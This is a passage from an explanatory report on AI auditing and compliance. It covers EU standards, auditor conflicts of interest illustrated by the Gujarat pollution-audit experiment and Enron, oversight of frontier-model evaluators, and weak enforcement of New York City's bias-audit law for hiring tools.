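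The first of these standards, EN 18286, covers the quality management system the Act requires of companies providing high-risk AI (CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission published the reference on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. So the first standard to gain this status also concerns the organisation more than the product. In July, standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still to come. A fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, compiled in the second half of 2026, lists 18 publications from the European AI standards committee and another 35 in development.

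The standards are late. They were originally due in April 2025, but the Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026, according to the Council of the EU. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a draft could skip the final vote if the preceding consultation went well. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments from that consultation would then have to wait for the next version.

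The delay also affected the law. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, cites late standards as one reason compliance had been harder than expected. Most duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026).

Outsiders have also found the drafting of the EU's AI standards hard to follow. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make it more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

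### What a certificate does not prove

Suppose the company that built the hiring program has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The supermarket chain can reasonably infer that the company has made someone responsible for assessing risks and has a procedure for correcting problems. The chain can't infer that the program is accurate or fair, because the standard sets no maximum error rate or minimum impact ratio. The company could measure an impact ratio of 0.70, record its reasons for accepting the risk and keep the certificate. The certificate may also cover only some of the company's products.

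EN 18286 has a similar limit. A company that follows it is presumed to meet the AI Act's quality management requirements, but the presumption doesn't cover whether a particular model is accurate or secure. The supermarket chain would still have to ask for test results.

### Audit-washing

A company that advertises such a certificate as proof of a fair product is audit-washing, which means using an inadequate audit to "claim credit without doing the work", as the German Marshall Fund puts it. The audit may be inadequate because its criteria are so vague that almost any result counts as success, or because its scope is so narrow that it misses the main risks.

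An audit can fall short even when the auditors are honest and willing to criticize. Facebook's civil rights auditors wrote a harsh report, and the German Marshall Fund considered them independent. But they worked without predetermined standards and examined only the United States, at a time when Facebook's human rights record elsewhere was under heavy scrutiny.

Frontier developers have even more scope for this, because each runs many models and versions. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can correctly find that a company's public chatbot is well controlled but miss an internal model with wider permissions. Auditors might also approve the security of the public service even though the model weights behind it are poorly protected.

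Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose their access and methods so that readers can interpret the results. Brundage and colleagues give an example of a suitable AAL-1 conclusion: in a three-week evaluation using only queries, the auditors found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. If the developer's press release leaves out the evaluation's length and the auditors' limited access, readers may conclude that the system is safe.

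## Can an auditor be independent of the company it audits?

A developer can leave awkward details out of its press release because it usually controls the terms of the audit. It chooses the auditor, pays the fee, decides what the auditor may see, and can hire someone else next time. The auditor therefore has a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks for a favourable report.

Suppose two consultancies offer to audit the hiring program. One would report the impact ratio of 0.70 as a serious problem. The other would look for a different set of old applications, on which the ratio is 0.82. If the software company can choose between them, the second consultancy will get more work. The best evidence on how much this choice matters comes from factories in India.

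### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, whose staff were supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the Board to test a different arrangement.

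Under the old rules, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for filing false reports. Even so, plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper set of measurements cost around 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

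The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, so the plant had no say over the fee.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "back-checks" but not when they would happen.
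- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also made unannounced checks at a sample of plants in the old system, which allowed the researchers to compare the two.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
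| Engineers' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit.

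Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. The improvement therefore did not come from using better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured the plants' pollution. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the old system increased the estimated reduction. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

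The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the pollution cuts, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits how the Board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than 50%. More honest audits therefore reduced pollution mainly where a bad result was likely to bring a heavy penalty.

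The researchers tested the reforms as a package, so they could not say how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without checks, auditors could pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. Checks alone would do little if plants could still shop for a lenient auditor. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it began at the same time for every plant in the new system. A tentative estimate put the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

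In 2015 the Board began randomly assigning auditors to plants across the state. Its software now makes the matches, so neither the auditors nor the officials can choose them.

### What carries over to AI

J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* argues that adapted versions of these reforms would probably produce similar results in other industries, almost all of which have the same conflict of interest. AI auditing has it too, but some of the reforms would be harder to copy there.

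Back-checks worked in Gujarat because two engineers measuring the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar numbers, and the law sets a limit for those numbers. A bias audit of hiring software can be checked in nearly the same way, because a second auditor could recalculate the impact ratio from the same applications. A large difference would mean that one of the auditors had made a mistake or cheated.

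Two competent teams testing a frontier model can get very different results, as OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute did when they tested whether Astra would attack forbidden targets. A regulator therefore could not safely cut one team's pay just because the other found more. But it could have a second team rerun a sample of the first team's tests on the same version of the model. That would catch invented scores, the main problem in Gujarat, but not an auditor who had chosen easy tests.

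Random assignment is also harder with fewer auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all taking the same kinds of measurement. Frontier evaluators are more specialised. Apollo Research, for example, mainly tests for deception, and SecureBio for biological risks. A regulator would have to draw from the few groups qualified to examine a particular risk. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in industries where they need time to learn a client's business, and this suggestion would apply to frontier developers.

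Gujarat was also unusually ready for reform. 3ie, which helped fund the study, credits the state's history of court-monitored pollution regulation, its citizen activism, and broad agreement that the old audits were failing. The Board could also shut down a plant. A regulator without similar powers might get more honest audits of AI systems but not safer systems.

### Enron and the limits of reputation

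The value of a good reputation can give auditors a reason to report honestly, but in Gujarat the market for good auditors was too small to make the old system reliable. Some auditors there still performed well. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) suggests that they survived by using their good name to shield selected clients from the regulator. Plants with better auditors incurred fewer costly penalties, and better auditors seemed to earn more, though the estimates of their pay are imprecise.

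The accountancy firm Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest in the world, had far more reputation to lose. Yet it approved Enron's accounts for years before an accounting scandal bankrupted the energy company in 2001. Andersen collapsed the following year.

Brundage and colleagues cite Enron as a warning about auditors that get most of their revenue from a few large clients. They note that other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. But Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so a firm-wide limit would not have caught the problem. The Houston office that handled the account depended on it much more than the firm as a whole did.

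Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies and restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they audited. Companies continued to hire and pay their own auditors.

### What is known about AI auditors

Nobody has back-checked a large sample of AI audits, so there is no figure for AI comparable to the 29% found in Gujarat. Most of the evidence is about the conditions in which auditors work. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, drew on an anonymous survey of 152 people in the field and interviews with ten industry leaders. It recommended that the law require disclosure of key audit findings, and that the field formally evaluate and perhaps accredit its auditors.

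HireVue's audit shows what can happen without such a law. In January 2021 the company announced that an outside audit had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. HireVue had hired the auditor, O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, and readers could see the report only under a nondisclosure agreement. Alex Engler, a researcher at Brookings, read it and objected that it covered one narrow use of the software and left out the facial analysis that critics had attacked. An auditor can do careful work within a narrow scope and still have little control over how the client advertises it.

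Philanthropy and payments from developers fund frontier AI evaluators, according to Brundage and colleagues' survey of the field as of December 2025. Developers negotiate a separate, confidential contract for almost every evaluation, covering its scope, the evaluator's access and what the evaluator may publish. Some developers do not name the evaluator. Google DeepMind, for instance, often mentions outside testing without identifying who did it.

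An auditor's need for access may threaten its independence more than payment does. A non-profit that refuses fees from developers still needs permission to test the next model, and a developer could withhold it after a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues describe this as a pressure evaluators may face, but they do not document a case in which one softened its findings. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate frontier models, including METR, Apollo and Transluce. They know evaluation contracts well, but their organisations could also gain from a law that required more audits.

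Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier models, and many of the experts who could join them own shares in AI companies. They recommend that a lead auditor have no direct stake in the company being audited and that everyone else on the team disclose any they have.

Eight organisations, including METR, Transluce and RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Under its first standard, payment should not depend on the results, and evaluators should disclose any financial dependence on the developer. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with testers. These steps help readers see a conflict of interest, but the developer can still drop an evaluator it dislikes.

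### Licensing, pooled fees and assignment

Licensing would keep out unqualified auditors, but Gujarat had licensing and its audits were still unreliable. The Board could withdraw an auditor's certificate for false reporting, but it was unlikely to discover false reports because its review of the audits was mostly a formality. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a body that inspects auditors' work and can revoke their accreditation, like the one that oversees US financial auditors. The field is already small, and strict entry rules would leave developers and regulators with even fewer auditors to choose from.

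Developers could stop paying auditors directly and instead pay a levy into a fund, run by a regulator or an industry body, that pays the auditors. By itself, this does not stop a developer from choosing the most lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay for audits. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to want accurate audits of the harms it covers, but some insurers exclude harm from AI. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one payment model, because there is little evidence on the alternatives, but they called for progress towards one by the end of 2026.

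If a regulator assigns the auditor, the developer can't shop around or threaten to take its business elsewhere. Assignment and pooled fees have better evidence behind them than the other remedies, although that evidence comes from using them together, along with back-checks. A frontier developer could still obstruct the auditor by delaying documents or limiting access to the model, so the law would have to give the auditor a right to the documents and the model. Such a right mattered less in Gujarat, where auditors mainly needed access to the chimney and the drain.

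### Rotation, publication and outsiders

Rotation rules require a company to change auditors every few years, before the two become too close. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reporting, probably because each new auditor had the same incentives as the last. After Enron, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of compulsory rotation for financial auditors, but Congress did not adopt it. Rotation would be expensive for frontier developers because each new auditor may need months to understand the company and its systems.

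A related rule would require a cooling-off period for people moving between developers and auditors. Brundage and colleagues accept that a long period might exclude too many experts. They suggest letting recent employees of AI companies work on narrow technical questions under a lead auditor who has no such ties.

A right to publish would have reduced HireVue's control over its audit, because the auditor could have corrected the publicity. But the right to publish would not protect an auditor from losing the next contract, so it would work better if someone other than the developer chose the auditor. Developers also have legitimate secrets, and readers can't tell whether a redacted paragraph hides a security flaw or an embarrassment. When METR reviewed a risk report from Anthropic, it dealt with this problem by reading an unredacted version and saying publicly whether the redactions were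 reasonable.

Outside researchers with no contract have no fee or special access to lose, but they may have to break a company's terms of use. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a developer would notice someone splitting a cyberattack into harmless-looking requests across several accounts. Asking permission could spoil the test, because the developer may then treat those accounts differently, but the developer could ban or sue a researcher who doesn't ask. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour for good-faith research that follows established good practice. The safe harbour would help only after a system's release, so it cannot replace an auditor with earlier access.

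### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies to verify the slowdown. At Anthropic, the evaluators would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

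Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that Amodei's view of the task was "extremely naive". He fears that evaluators with a badge and a desk would make friends at the company and then find it hard to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

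Yet Chiodo also thinks that auditors need people more than documents. He argues that a million files are as useless to an auditor as none. He wants the audit team to include someone with the expertise of each role on the development team. Auditors who interview staff for months will get to know them even without working in the same office, so any deep audit carries a risk of capture. Moving evaluators between companies would reduce that risk, as would having colleagues outside the company review their conclusions.

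The objection to redactions is harder to answer. Chiodo thinks that a company that reserves the right to withhold material in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial. Amodei's ban on hiding unfavourable findings helps only if someone can enforce it, because a company could describe almost any embarrassing detail as proprietary. An outside arbitrator could settle disputes, or the evaluators could say publicly when they disagree with a redaction.

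Anthropic could also end an arrangement it had set up voluntarily. The proposal would give evaluators much better access than they usually get, but it would not by itself remove the company's power to choose or dismiss them.

### Who controls a government tester?

A government tester doesn't depend on the developer's fees, but it still answers to superiors in government. The US Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests frontier models. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross,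 the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited the two men to co-manage the centre.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, cites two unnamed former officials who said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

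Neither report gives an example of the White House changing a test result. But the centre had already stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its leadership was also unstable. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. As of 8 November, the head of the centre's parent institute was also the centre's acting director.

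A director with a fixed term would be harder to pressure, and a duty to publish results would make interference easier to detect. Without published results, outsiders can't tell whether the centre found nothing wrong, found a problem that the developer fixed, or found one that someone chose not to disclose.

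## What happened when New York City made bias audits compulsory?

New York City tried to solve this problem for hiring software by making employers publish their audit results. The law was enacted on 11 December 2021, according to *NYC Local Law 144*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023. New York was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). But few employers have published an audit, and researchers still can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination.

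### What an employer has to do

Under Local Law 144, employers and employment agencies may use certain automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotions in the city only if an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the result. But the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, so this is a second-party audit with the same conflict of interest as the old system in Gujarat.

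The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. The audit covers the subgroups that the EEOC's guidance lets employers skip, but it does not have to cover age or disability.

If a tool selects candidates, the auditor compares selection rates. If it only scores them, the auditor compares what the city's rule calls "scoring rates", the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a disparity among the top scorers. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply to the supermarket chain, and 53% of the men and 47% of the women score above the median. The published impact ratio is 0.89. If the chain interviews only the top tenth of applicants, made up of 12% of the men and 8% of the women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.67.

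An auditor can also leave out any racial or ethnic group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because ratios for very small groups are unreliable. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups.

Cen and Alur point out that the law and the rule also leave open how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can exclude data from particular periods as long as the employer discloses this. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also identified problems with the data, the groups covered and the metrics. They work for a company that sells auditing software, but they collected and analysed audits done under the law.

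The employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website. It must also tell candidates that it will use the tool and what kind of data the tool collects. *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026) gives the notice period as at least 10 business days. Candidates can ask for a different process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it.

Fines start at $500 for a first violation and rise to a maximum of $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues note that the law does not make clear whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job advertisement, so the total could be higher. Job applicants can't sue under Local Law 144.

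Local Law 144 lets an employer use the tool regardless of the audit's result. If the hiring program had an impact ratio of 0.30, the chain could publish that figure and keep using the program. But it could still be liable under other discrimination laws, and the published ratio might help someone sue.

### Employers decide whether the law applies to them

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a simple output, such as a score or recommendation, if employers use that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, spent months working out what this phrase meant. Freedberg, Ray and Paretti gave the original start date as 1 January 2023 in *New York City Enacts Law that Hinders Use of Automated Tools*. According to Inside Privacy's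 *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*, the department published two drafts of its rule, in September and December 2022. It issued the final version in April 2023.

Under the final rule, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. The supermarket chain could therefore use the same program with or without an audit:

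| How the chain uses the score | Does it need an audit? |
|---|---|
| It interviews the 50 highest scorers and considers nothing else | Yes |
| The score counts for 40%, experience for 30% and availability for 30% | Yes |
| The score counts for 30%, experience for 40% and availability for 30% | No |
| A low score overrules a recruiter who wanted to interview someone | Yes |

Gibson Dunn (2023), a law firm, noted within weeks that employers could apparently use a tool without an audit if its output fell outside these cases. The employer makes that judgement itself and does not have to report it to anyone. Federal agencies can similarly decide for themselves that an AI system is not the "principal basis" for a decision, but they have to publish inventories of their systems.

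Some employers seem unsure whether the law covers their tools. Wright and colleagues found one that had posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Others told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which is not enough to exempt them from the law.

The law also puts the duty to audit on employers. The city has power over employers within its borders, but not over software companies elsewhere. Most employers lease their tools from a developer, so neither they nor their auditors usually have direct access to the training data or the inner workings of the tool.

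### The search for published audits

Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* reports that the Cybersecurity Law Report had found audit results from only five companies by 13 September 2023, ten weeks after enforcement began.

Wright and colleagues then organised a much larger search. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. The researchers drew these at random from a list of 511, mostly companies that had hired Cornell graduates or were leading providers of internships. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

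| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent directly to applicants. But the list of 511 included employers the researchers already knew had published audits, which may have raised the 5% figure. Graduate employers may also differ from supermarkets and warehouses.

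A later search found more audits, but not many. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) looked for all public audits up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits of tools. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

The 95% of employers with no visible audit were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used hiring software, or may have used it in a way the rule exempts. Others may have posted an audit somewhere hard to find. Still others may have broken the law because they had never heard of it, had not yet found an auditor or were hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

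Calculating the compliance rate requires knowing how many of the 391 employers had covered tools, and that number is missing. If 100 had one, including all 18 that posted audits, then 18% complied with the duty to publish. If only 20 had one, 90% did. Both percentages assume that the law required all 18 to publish, but some cautious employers may have done so voluntarily.

The published audits were also of little use to job seekers. Students often found nothing in 30 minutes, after clicking through an average of 17 pages for a notice and 19 for an audit. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained its figures well enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. Even an applicant who understood the figures would not know whether the employer's human recruiters were any fairer.

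### Nearly all the published ratios pass

The 18 employers had posted 13 different reports, because some used their software supplier's report. The reports contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. Taken at face value, that suggests hiring tools in New York almost always satisfy the four-fifths rule.

For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed workers in the audit industry. Wright and colleagues report that the interviewees said many, and perhaps most, of the tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Several audit companies also had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit.

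At least one employer took down its audit report, which other researchers had archived and which showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not reply when Wright and colleagues asked about it, and may have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

The interviews and the published ratios are consistent with each other if employers mostly publish good results. But the 386 ratios come from only 13 reports, so they are weaker evidence than results from 386 different tools. The interviewees also gave impressions rather than counts, and auditors may see an unusual set of clients. Using the median for scoring tools could also keep some published ratios above 0.8 even if no one withheld a report. Even so, the published audits are a poor guide to how fair the city's hiring tools are overall.

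### Two years of weak enforcement

In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this when the law passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Mayuga added that the department had not received many complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach".

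The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. In December 2025 he called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes his findings in more detail, but they write for a consultancy that sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

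The Comptroller's staff made test complaints through 311, the city's public services line. Most of the calls never reached the department, and many went to other agencies. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The small number of real complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers were complying. Applicants would also struggle to know when to complain, since an employer that ignores the law probably won't tell them it is using an automated tool.

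The Comptroller also repeated the department's review of 32 companies. The department had found one case of non-compliance, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor RiskTemplate. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations, involving the quality of audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Nobody had fully investigated these potential violations.

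All 32 companies had already published audits. The department worked from lists of such companies compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so it did not check companies that had posted no audit on their websites.

It is unclear whether the law let the department look for the others without first receiving a complaint. Wright and colleagues believed it did not. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law allowed proactive enforcement but that the department rarely used it.

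### What has the city changed?

The department replied to the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of his 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to:

- make complaints easier to file and track;
- monitor whether employers renew their audits each year;
- get technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation;
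- interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools.

The city's enforcement agency refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a way of finding violations that didn't depend on complaints. It also declined to investigate every potential violation the Comptroller had found, though it might look at some. The main gap in enforcement therefore remains, because an employer that publishes nothing still has little to fear unless someone complains.

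Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and it has a new Research and Analytics Division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert of 17 November. The firm lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated employment tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported on 7 October 2026 that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

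The new commissioner may not feel bound by the earlier refusals. The department's bigger budget may let it enforce the law better, but doesn't show that it will, and much of its recent work concerns pricing and subscriptions. The law's basic duties had not changed by August 2026, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) described the same annual audit, published summary and notice to candidates.

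### Is it cheaper to comply?

An employer that thinks only about money would compare the cost of an audit with the fine it expects to pay for skipping one. Suppose it uses a covered tool every day for a year without an audit. The first day costs $500 and the other 364 cost up to $1,500 each:

$500 + (364 × $1,500) = $546,500

Wright and colleagues give a maximum of $547,500, which charges $1,500 for the first day as well. Both figures assume one violation a day.

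If an audit costs $20,000 (an assumed figure), the expected fine is larger than the cost of the audit only when the chance of being fined is above $20,000 / $546,500, or about 3.7%. An employer that expected even occasional inspections should therefore pay for the audit.

The chance of a fine must be much higher to make compliance the cheaper choice if the department fines employers for less than a full year or charges less than the maximum. It must also be higher if the employer worries about lawsuits. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle an EEOC case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. If an employer expects a low published ratio to raise its chance of a lawsuit of that size by ten percentage points, publishing adds an expected legal cost of $36,500 to the $20,000 audit.

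| Assumption | Fine if caught | Cost of complying | Chance of a fine above which complying is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full year at the maximum rate | $546,500 | $20,000 | 3.7% |
| A full year at $500 a day | $182,500 | $20,000 | 11% |
| Thirty days at the maximum rate | $44,000 | $20,000 | 45% |
| A full year at the maximum rate, with a risk of lawsuits | $546,500 | $56,500 | 10% |

The chance of a fine is unknown, but between 2023 and 2025 it was probably very low for an employer that had posted nothing, because the department relied on complaints and most of the Comptroller's test complaints never reached it. Some employers would still comply out of respect for the law or to protect their reputation, which a large company might not want to risk to save $20,000.

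### Why are so few audits visible?

Some employers are exempt. Of the 26 that answered the Consumer Reports survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One employer said it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City to comply with the law, but used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers giving up the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law. Dropping a tool removes any bias it had, but the recruiters who replace it may be more or less biased than it was.

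The survey can't show how often employers are actually exempt, because so few replied and nobody checked their answers. The rule's definition also makes those answers hard to check. An investigator would need to see an employer's internal procedures to find out whether a score counts for 30% or 40% of a decision, and even then, recruiters may not follow the written weights.

Weak enforcement helps explain why an employer with a covered tool would never order an audit. It does not fully explain why an employer would pay for an audit and then keep it private, since the money is already spent. Fear of lawsuits better explains that, and it would also account for the shortage of low ratios among the published audits. An employer's lawyers could reasonably advise that a city fine is a smaller risk than publishing evidence that someone might use to sue.

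Federal regulators are less of a threat to employers than when Wright and colleagues wrote, but private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue, so employers have a reason to withhold poor results. The available evidence can't show how much each explanation contributes, because there is no official record of who uses a covered tool.

Wright and colleagues propose defining a covered tool by its purpose, so that any system that scores or ranks job applicants would need an audit, however much weight the employer gives the score. They also suggest a public repository for the audit reports. With both changes, a missing report from an employer known to use such a tool would be much stronger evidence of a violation. Employers would still have an incentive to hide a low ratio, but Wright and colleagues suggest that a minimum permitted ratio or a safe harbour could reduce that incentive.

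## Which other laws require a check before a system is put into use?

New York City lets an employer use a hiring program regardless of what its audit finds. Other governments differ on who checks a system, what they check it against, whether a failed check keeps it out of use, and whether the public sees the result. The European Union has the most detailed rules, but its duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 but repealed the law's main checks before they took effect. Canada and China already require checks, for very different purposes.

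### Which systems the EU treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the "provider", usually the developer that sells the system under its own name. The Act covers providers that sell in the EU wherever they are based, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The EU can therefore hold a Californian developer responsible for a hiring program that a German supermarket uses, whereas New York can hold only the employer responsible.

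A system is normally high-risk if its purpose falls within one of the eight areas in the Act's Annex III. These are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as welfare and credit, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. The hiring program is on the list, and a welfare model like Amsterdam's Smart Check probably is too.

AI in a physical product can also be high-risk. This applies if EU product law requires an outside assessment of that kind of product, and the AI is either a safety component of the product or the product itself. Society for Computers and Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives lifts and toys as examples.

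The July 2026 regulation amending the Act, known as the "digital omnibus", narrowed this product category. According to the text in the EU's Official Journal, AI that only adds convenience or improves performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. The omnibus also removed machinery from the Act's main high-risk rules. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

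A provider can decide that its system in a listed area is not high-risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exemption, so the developer of a program that scores job applicants could not use it. A provider that uses the exemption must record its reasoning before selling the system and register the system in an EU database.

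The omnibus kept that registration duty but no longer requires the entry to include a short summary of the provider's reasons. Outsiders will be able to see which exemption a provider claimed but not why it thought the exemption applied. Authorities can still ask for the provider's full reasoning, whereas New York employers do not have to report theirs.

### What a provider must show

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that it has:

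- identified and reduced the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights;
- used relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examined the data for bias;
- written technical documentation and built in automatic logs;
- given deployers instructions that include the system's accuracy and known limits;
- made it possible for people to oversee the system;
- achieved an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

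The provider also needs a quality management system, the subject of the first European standard.

The Act sets no maximum error rate or minimum impact ratio. The developer of the hiring program would have to look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate measures against them, but would decide for itself whether any remaining disparity was acceptable.

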